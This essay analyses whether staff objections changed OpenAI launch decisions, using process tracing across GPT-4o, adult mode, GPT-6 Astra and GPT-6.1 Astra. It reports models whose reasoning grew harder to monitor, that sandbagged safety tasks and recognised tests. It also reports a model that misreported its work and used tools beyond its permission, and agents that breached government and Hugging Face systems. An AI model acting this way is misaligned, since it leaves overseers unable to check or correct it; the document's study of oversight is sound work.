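| Standard for stopping | The law | Temperature limits that engineers and managers disputed | Often only the company's own framework |
| Time to object | Often years | One evening | Days or weeks |
| Pressure not to wait | Executives' wish to hide the fraud | A customer and its schedule | Revenue and rivals |
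| When harm shows | When someone exposes it | Within 73 seconds | Perhaps slowly, or without a clear cause |

The main reason to be careful in applying the fraud studies to AI is the lack of a legal standard for judging warnings. Dyck and colleagues could screen out weak accusations by looking at dismissals and settlements, but nobody can do that for a warning that a model might be dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that even releasing a model against the company's own safety policy might break no law, and SB 53 has only partly closed that gap. Safety staff are therefore more like the Thiokol engineers, who disputed a judgement, than like an accountant who has found false entries.

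The figures on retaliation may overstate what AI staff stand to lose. Many employees in Dyck and colleagues' study had to move to another industry, and often to another town. AI researchers are scarcer and better paid, and rivals compete for them. These advantages help people who resign more than people who leak or complain to a regulator, because a new employer may worry that someone who leaked or complained will do it again.

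Competition makes it harder for objectors to win. NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, but no competitor was about to fly the same mission, whereas an AI company's rivals may release a similar model within weeks. Short release cycles also leave too little time for most of the methods that expose fraud. In Beri and Baker's sample, continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, which gave whistleblowers time to report it to one recipient after another.

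Dissent procedures would have to be much faster to matter for a launch. Some industries already let workers stop work first and argue afterwards. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt the line if they suspect a fault. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for a government-run AI project. Any member of the technical staff could pause a training run, but extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit sabotage and false alarms.

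An AI company could apply the same idea to releases by delaying a launch for, say, five days whenever an evaluator objects in writing, while a panel reviews the objection. Executives could still release the model after that, but staff would no longer need to threaten anyone to get the time that Thiokol's engineers lacked.

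## Launches compared: which were held, and did dissent hold them?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, although some of its researchers were worried about the model and the company had found its reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. On September 28 it scrapped the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns researchers had raised in testing. Staff had also objected to two earlier launch plans. OpenAI shipped GPT-4o on schedule in May 2024 and reportedly shelved an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in March 2026. Judging whether dissent explains any of these outcomes requires considering what else could have caused them.

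### How to judge influence on one decision

To judge whether dissent held a launch, an investigator needs to know when the objection reached someone who could act on it and when that person decided. The date of the decision is often hard to find, because companies may announce a decision weeks after making it. An objection can only have caused the decision if it came first, and even then, anything else that happened in the same weeks might have caused it.

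The next step, which political scientists call process tracing, is to list the rival explanations and work out what evidence should exist if each were true. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes two especially useful tests. In a "hoop test", an explanation fails if evidence it requires is missing. A "smoking gun" test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way. For a launch, an objection made before the decision only passes the hoop test, which leaves dissent as a possible explanation. A planning memo warning that the alignment team will quit if the model ships would be a smoking gun.

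| Possible cause of a held launch | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Test results | Scores below a standard that staff set beforehand; similar models that passed and shipped |
| Recent accidents | New tests for the same fault; a halt to other work with the same risk |
| Public or political pressure | Messages about reporters or lawmakers; a plan that changed just after a story or before a hearing |
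| Commercial reasons | Sales forecasts; a shortage of computing power; a better product almost ready |
| Fear of staff reaction | Notes on who might leave; offers to keep them; testimony from managers or from people who made threats |

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each piece of evidence *E*:

odds after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* if staff pressure decided it) / P(*E* if something else did)

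Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that fear of resignations decided a cancellation (all figures here are invented). The company then announces that the model failed its tests. It would say this 95% of the time if something else had decided the matter, and perhaps 80% of the time if fear of resignations had, since few companies would admit to that. The announcement therefore lowers the chance only slightly, to about 17%. Suppose instead that a memo comes to light naming researchers who are likely to quit. If such a memo would exist in 30% of cases where that fear was decisive and 1% of the others, the chance rises from 20% to about 88%.

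### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The Washington Post reported on July 12 that OpenAI had given testers about a week to check the model for catastrophic risks, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI answered that it had not cut corners, but one representative admitted that this was "just not the best way to do it".

That September, The Wall Street Journal added that executives had wanted to present the model before Google's developer conference, which opened on May 14. It reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days and that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In August, OpenAI's safety report had rated persuasion "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release.

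The Post's story appeared 60 days after the launch, too late to affect it. Staff complaints during testing could have affected the launch, but OpenAI kept to its schedule. The date of Google's conference is a good explanation. Executives had a strong reason to meet that deadline, and staff had no comparable leverage to delay the launch.

The story could still have improved the testing of later models. OpenAI said it was rethinking its process, and it made several safety announcements that week, including a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Verge wrote that these looked like "defensive window dressing". Testers of o3 had only days in April 2025, so if OpenAI did allow more time after GPT-4o, it did so for less than a year.

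The testers' complaint was about how much OpenAI could have known on May 13. None of the catastrophes they were looking for followed the launch, which is a point in OpenAI's favour but doesn't resolve that complaint. NASA had also flown several shuttle missions with damaged seals before it lost Challenger.

### ChatGPT's adult mode, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults. This launch had the longest public history of the four.

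| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman promises the feature for December |
| December 2025 | OpenAI moves it to the first quarter of 2026 |
| Early January 2026 | OpenAI dismisses Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed it |
| January 2026 | Members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being object |
| February 10, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissal |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the feature again, without a new date |
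| Late March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved it indefinitely |

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, and her team wrote the rules for what users could do with its products. According to the Journal, she had told colleagues that the feature could harm users, that OpenAI's defences against child-exploitation material were not good enough, and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers.

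OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to a summary of the Journal's report by KFGO, an American radio station.

The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a genuine complaint that happened to come while she was arguing about the feature. To tell which, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, what an investigator found, and how OpenAI had treated other people accused of the same thing. It would also help to know whether other staff who opposed adult mode kept their jobs. None of this is public. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, colleagues who saw only the order of events may have concluded that opposing a launch was dangerous.

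The objectors have a better claim to have contributed to the shelving. The Financial Times reported that staff and investors had raised concerns about the effects of sexual AI content. This is direct testimony that staff objections were among the reasons, although it comes from unnamed sources and does not show how much weight executives gave them. The dates also fit, because Beiermeister and the advisers had objected by January and the shelving came in March.

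At least three other explanations fit the same dates:

- **The technology was not ready.** The Journal reported in March that OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. An age check that lets through one minor in eight is a good reason to wait, whoever is objecting.
- **OpenAI had other priorities.** When it postponed the feature in early March, the company said it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. It announced the end of Sora at about the time of the shelving.
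- **Investors objected.** They could affect the company's next round of funding, which Beiermeister could not.

These causes probably worked together. The 12% figure later measured the problem Beiermeister had raised about teenagers, so executives who read the test result were in a sense considering the same objection again, now with a measurement. The first delay, in December, fits the technical explanation best, because OpenAI said then that it wanted to improve its age prediction.

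OpenAI also had little to lose by giving way, because adult mode was an optional feature of ChatGPT. In the earlier inequality, *D* was small, so even modest pressure from staff could have been enough. No public account describes anyone threatening to resign over it. The person with the best-documented objection had already lost her job by the time OpenAI did roughly what she had wanted.

### GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026

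The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about whether people could still follow its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI uses a second system to check this text for misbehaviour. Investigators had relied on the same kind of text to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI used a design known as a looped Transformer for part of Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an ordinary reasoning model passes its input once through all its layers, writes down a step, and reads that step back in before continuing. A looped model sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down, so some of its reasoning takes place in numbers that people can't read. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power, which is attractive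 to OpenAI because its customers complain about their bills.

The Information revealed the design the week of the launch. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised the testing of o3, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the method "potentially reckless". Several other experts were less worried about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

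OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied the day before the launch that the company had limited its use of the method to keep Astra's reasoning readable. He feared that "confused reporting" would itself start a race towards models nobody could monitor, according to The Next Web (2026). People on both sides of the argument had worked on a July 2025 paper by about forty researchers that called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety, according to the same article.

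OpenAI's own results supported the critics. In its summary of Astra's risks, OpenAI reported that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. It could also underperform undetected when testers told it to.

The company released Astra anyway, mainly because it had found these problems largely in tests where researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra seemed better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool, Codex, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as they had for Sol.

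The second reason is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Transformer noted that Astra often recognised when someone was testing it, which led Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators, to conclude that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to check whether it is behaving well because it knows it is in a test, and the ability to do that had declined.

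Two OpenAI researchers made similar points under their own names. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later fired, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability, because the company's strategy against misaligned models had no good substitute for it. Marcus Williams, who worked on monitoring, was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it did not like. In the remarks Transformer quoted, neither asked OpenAI to withdraw the model.

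The public objections came too late to have much chance of stopping the release. By September 1, OpenAI had judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and said the model would be available soon, which left the critics two or three days before the release.

They do not appear to have won more disclosure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability (pages 43 to 70), with separate results for normal and adversarial conditions and an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The company could hardly have run and written up those tests in the days after The Information's story. It had evidently been studying monitorability for some time, probably because researchers such as Korbak and Williams had made it part of their job.

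The criticism is more likely to have prompted a promise that Pachocki made at the launch. He said OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitorability beyond a certain level, and would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence". Transformer objected that if Astra had not already reached that level, nobody knew what the level was. Unless OpenAI states it, staff can't hold executives to it at the next launch, because they can't show that a model has crossed it.

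A stated threshold can make a difference. In August, the possibility that Astra would be rated Critical for cyberattacks slowed the project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model over cyber concerns. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI also considered the decline in monitorability serious, but the company responded with further research and extra monitoring, and released the model.

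### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled on September 28, 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI scrapped it over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, as Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told him the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects:

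- **Honesty about its work.** It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.
- **Staying within its permission.** It pressed on with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. Jain said it was less lazy, meaning less inclined to leave work unfinished (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The two may be connected, because a model that tries harder to finish a job has more occasion to ignore a limit that stands in its way.

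Reporters disagreed about what to call the decision. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, Beaumont wrote that it was delaying it, and the CBS News headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, fell in between. OpenAI did cancel in the sense that it gave up the model and turned to making later ones safer, but for customers the effect was closer to a delay. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade than they would have with an October launch.

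### What best explains the cancellation

**Test results** have the most direct support. Jain named two faults that tests can measure and described them as steps backwards from a model already on sale. OpenAI had also told the public on September 3 that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, so releasing a model that was worse at this a few weeks later would have been awkward.

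OpenAI also went ahead with GPT-6.1 Terra, another model of the same generation. On October 26 it published the model's safety report, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests of whether the model deceives users and respects warnings. If OpenAI had only wanted to look cautious that autumn or calm its staff, it would have had less reason to treat the two models differently.

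Test results can also explain why OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra differently. In its summary of that model's risks, OpenAI called alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on alignment tests but worse on monitorability, while GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment. A company that consistently put alignment scores first would have released GPT-6 Astra and held GPT-6.1 Astra even without dissent.

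OpenAI has not published the standard the model missed, which weakens this explanation. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" could describe a limit that staff set in advance or one that executives chose after seeing the results. An outsider would want to know the model's scores, when OpenAI set the pass mark, and who could have waived it.

Recent incidents probably explain why OpenAI treated those two faults as disqualifying. One of its agents had got into an Australian government health portal in June, and others had attacked Hugging Face in July. In the week before the cancellation, the company disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and it paused the training of its most advanced models. Unauthorised action was therefore the fault OpenAI had most recently had to explain in public, and the same score might have been accepted in the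 spring.

Public pressure had grown since Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk within a week. Altman had joined the calls for a slowdown, and releasing a model that had failed its tests would have made him look insincere. The news also came out the day before AI executives were due at the White House and before OpenAI's developer conference.

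This timing could have affected the announcement more than the decision. Jain gave Zeff an interview, so OpenAI helped shape the story, and a company might prefer to arrive at the White House having just held back a model. But it would be unlikely to cancel a product just before a developers' conference for publicity alone. If pressure was decisive, there should be messages from late September about how a launch would look, and the plan should have changed after September 8 without any new test results. No evidence of either has appeared.

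**Commercial reasons** made the cancellation easier. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and demand for it already exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity, so the company didn't urgently need a replacement. In November, OpenAI told customers that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If executives had some idea of this in September, giving up the model in between would have seemed a small loss.

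A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, because businesses that use an agent to write code need to know whether it ran the tests it reports running. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Another agent loose on a government website could have hurt that sale. Safety and profit favored the same decision here, so the case reveals little about what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

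**Fear of staff reaction** has the least support. Neither Beaumont nor Stanciuc reports that anyone threatened to resign over GPT-6.1 Astra. David Robinson announced his resignation only afterwards. The dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public that week, also makes it less likely that executives were anxious to keep such people happy.

Executives may have given up the model because they anticipated a reaction from staff. They had so little to lose by giving it up that even a small risk of resignations could have changed their decision, and they knew that Coxon's former colleagues had publicly agreed with him. But the public evidence doesn't show whether they acted for this reason or because of the test results.

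Most likely, researchers found two faults, recent accidents made those faults look serious, and OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, which made the decision easy. If so, safety staff influenced this launch a great deal through the formal procedure, since somebody had to design the tests, notice the decline and argue that it mattered. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra on the same two measures would help check this account. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers part of the comparison with a test of deception. If the later model had the same faults and OpenAI released it anyway, commercial or public pressure would better explain the decision in September.

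### The four launches side by side

| Launch | Objection | Channel | Date of objection | Outcome | Strength of attribution to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Too little time for testing | Staff to The Washington Post | July 12, 2024, two months after launch | Released on schedule | None for the launch; weak for later testing |
| Adult mode | Harm to users; access by minors | Internal objections, an advisory council, then the press | By January 2026 | Delayed twice, then reportedly shelved | Moderate, with investors and faulty age checks as rivals |
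| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning harder to monitor | Former staff, outside experts and two current researchers, in public | From the week of the launch | Released September 3, 2026 | None for the release; weak for Pachocki's promise |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonest reports; exceeding permission | Researchers in internal testing | Before September 28, 2026 | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 | Strong for formal advice; very weak for threats |

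GPT-6 Astra drew the loudest public criticism before a decision, and OpenAI released it. GPT-6.1 Astra drew hardly any before the company cancelled it, because few outsiders knew it existed. In both launches that OpenAI held, people inside or close to the company had objected to a measurable fault well before the planned date, and a delay would have done the company little harm. The fault in GPT-6 Astra was measurable too, but it was the company's flagship model and had already been delayed once.

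### The threats that nobody records

These four cases are a poor sample of what staff can do. All four come from OpenAI, which reporters follow closely and which publishes a lot about its models. They also left public evidence, which successful private threats seldom do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher privately threatens to resign over each of 40 launches, and the company gives way in 20. Only one of those successes becomes known, while five of the 20 people whose threats fail resign and say why. An outsider sees six cases and one success, and concludes that threats work about 17% of the time, when the real figure is 50%.

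The bias could also run the other way. Suppose another 100 researchers made threats, were ignored, and stayed. They would be embarrassed to mention it, so the outsider would still see one success in six, but the real rate would be 20 in 140, or about 14%. Secrecy hides failed bluffs as well as successful threats, and nobody knows which are more common, so staff don't necessarily have more leverage than the record suggests.

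Companies also choose which decisions to explain. OpenAI let its head of safety systems talk to a reporter about GPT-6.1 Astra, a favorable story in which its tests worked and its executives listened. It had no such reason to describe a launch that went ahead over a tester's objection. If held launches are more likely to become public when formal advice caused the hold, the public record will overstate the power of the formal procedure and understate the power of threats.

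Better records would have to begin before anyone knows the outcome of a launch decision. A company could log every written objection to a launch with its date, the planned release date and the reason for the final decision, and let outside assessors read the log later. The log would miss threats made only in conversation, but it would include objections that failed without becoming public, which are now almost as hard to find as those that worked.
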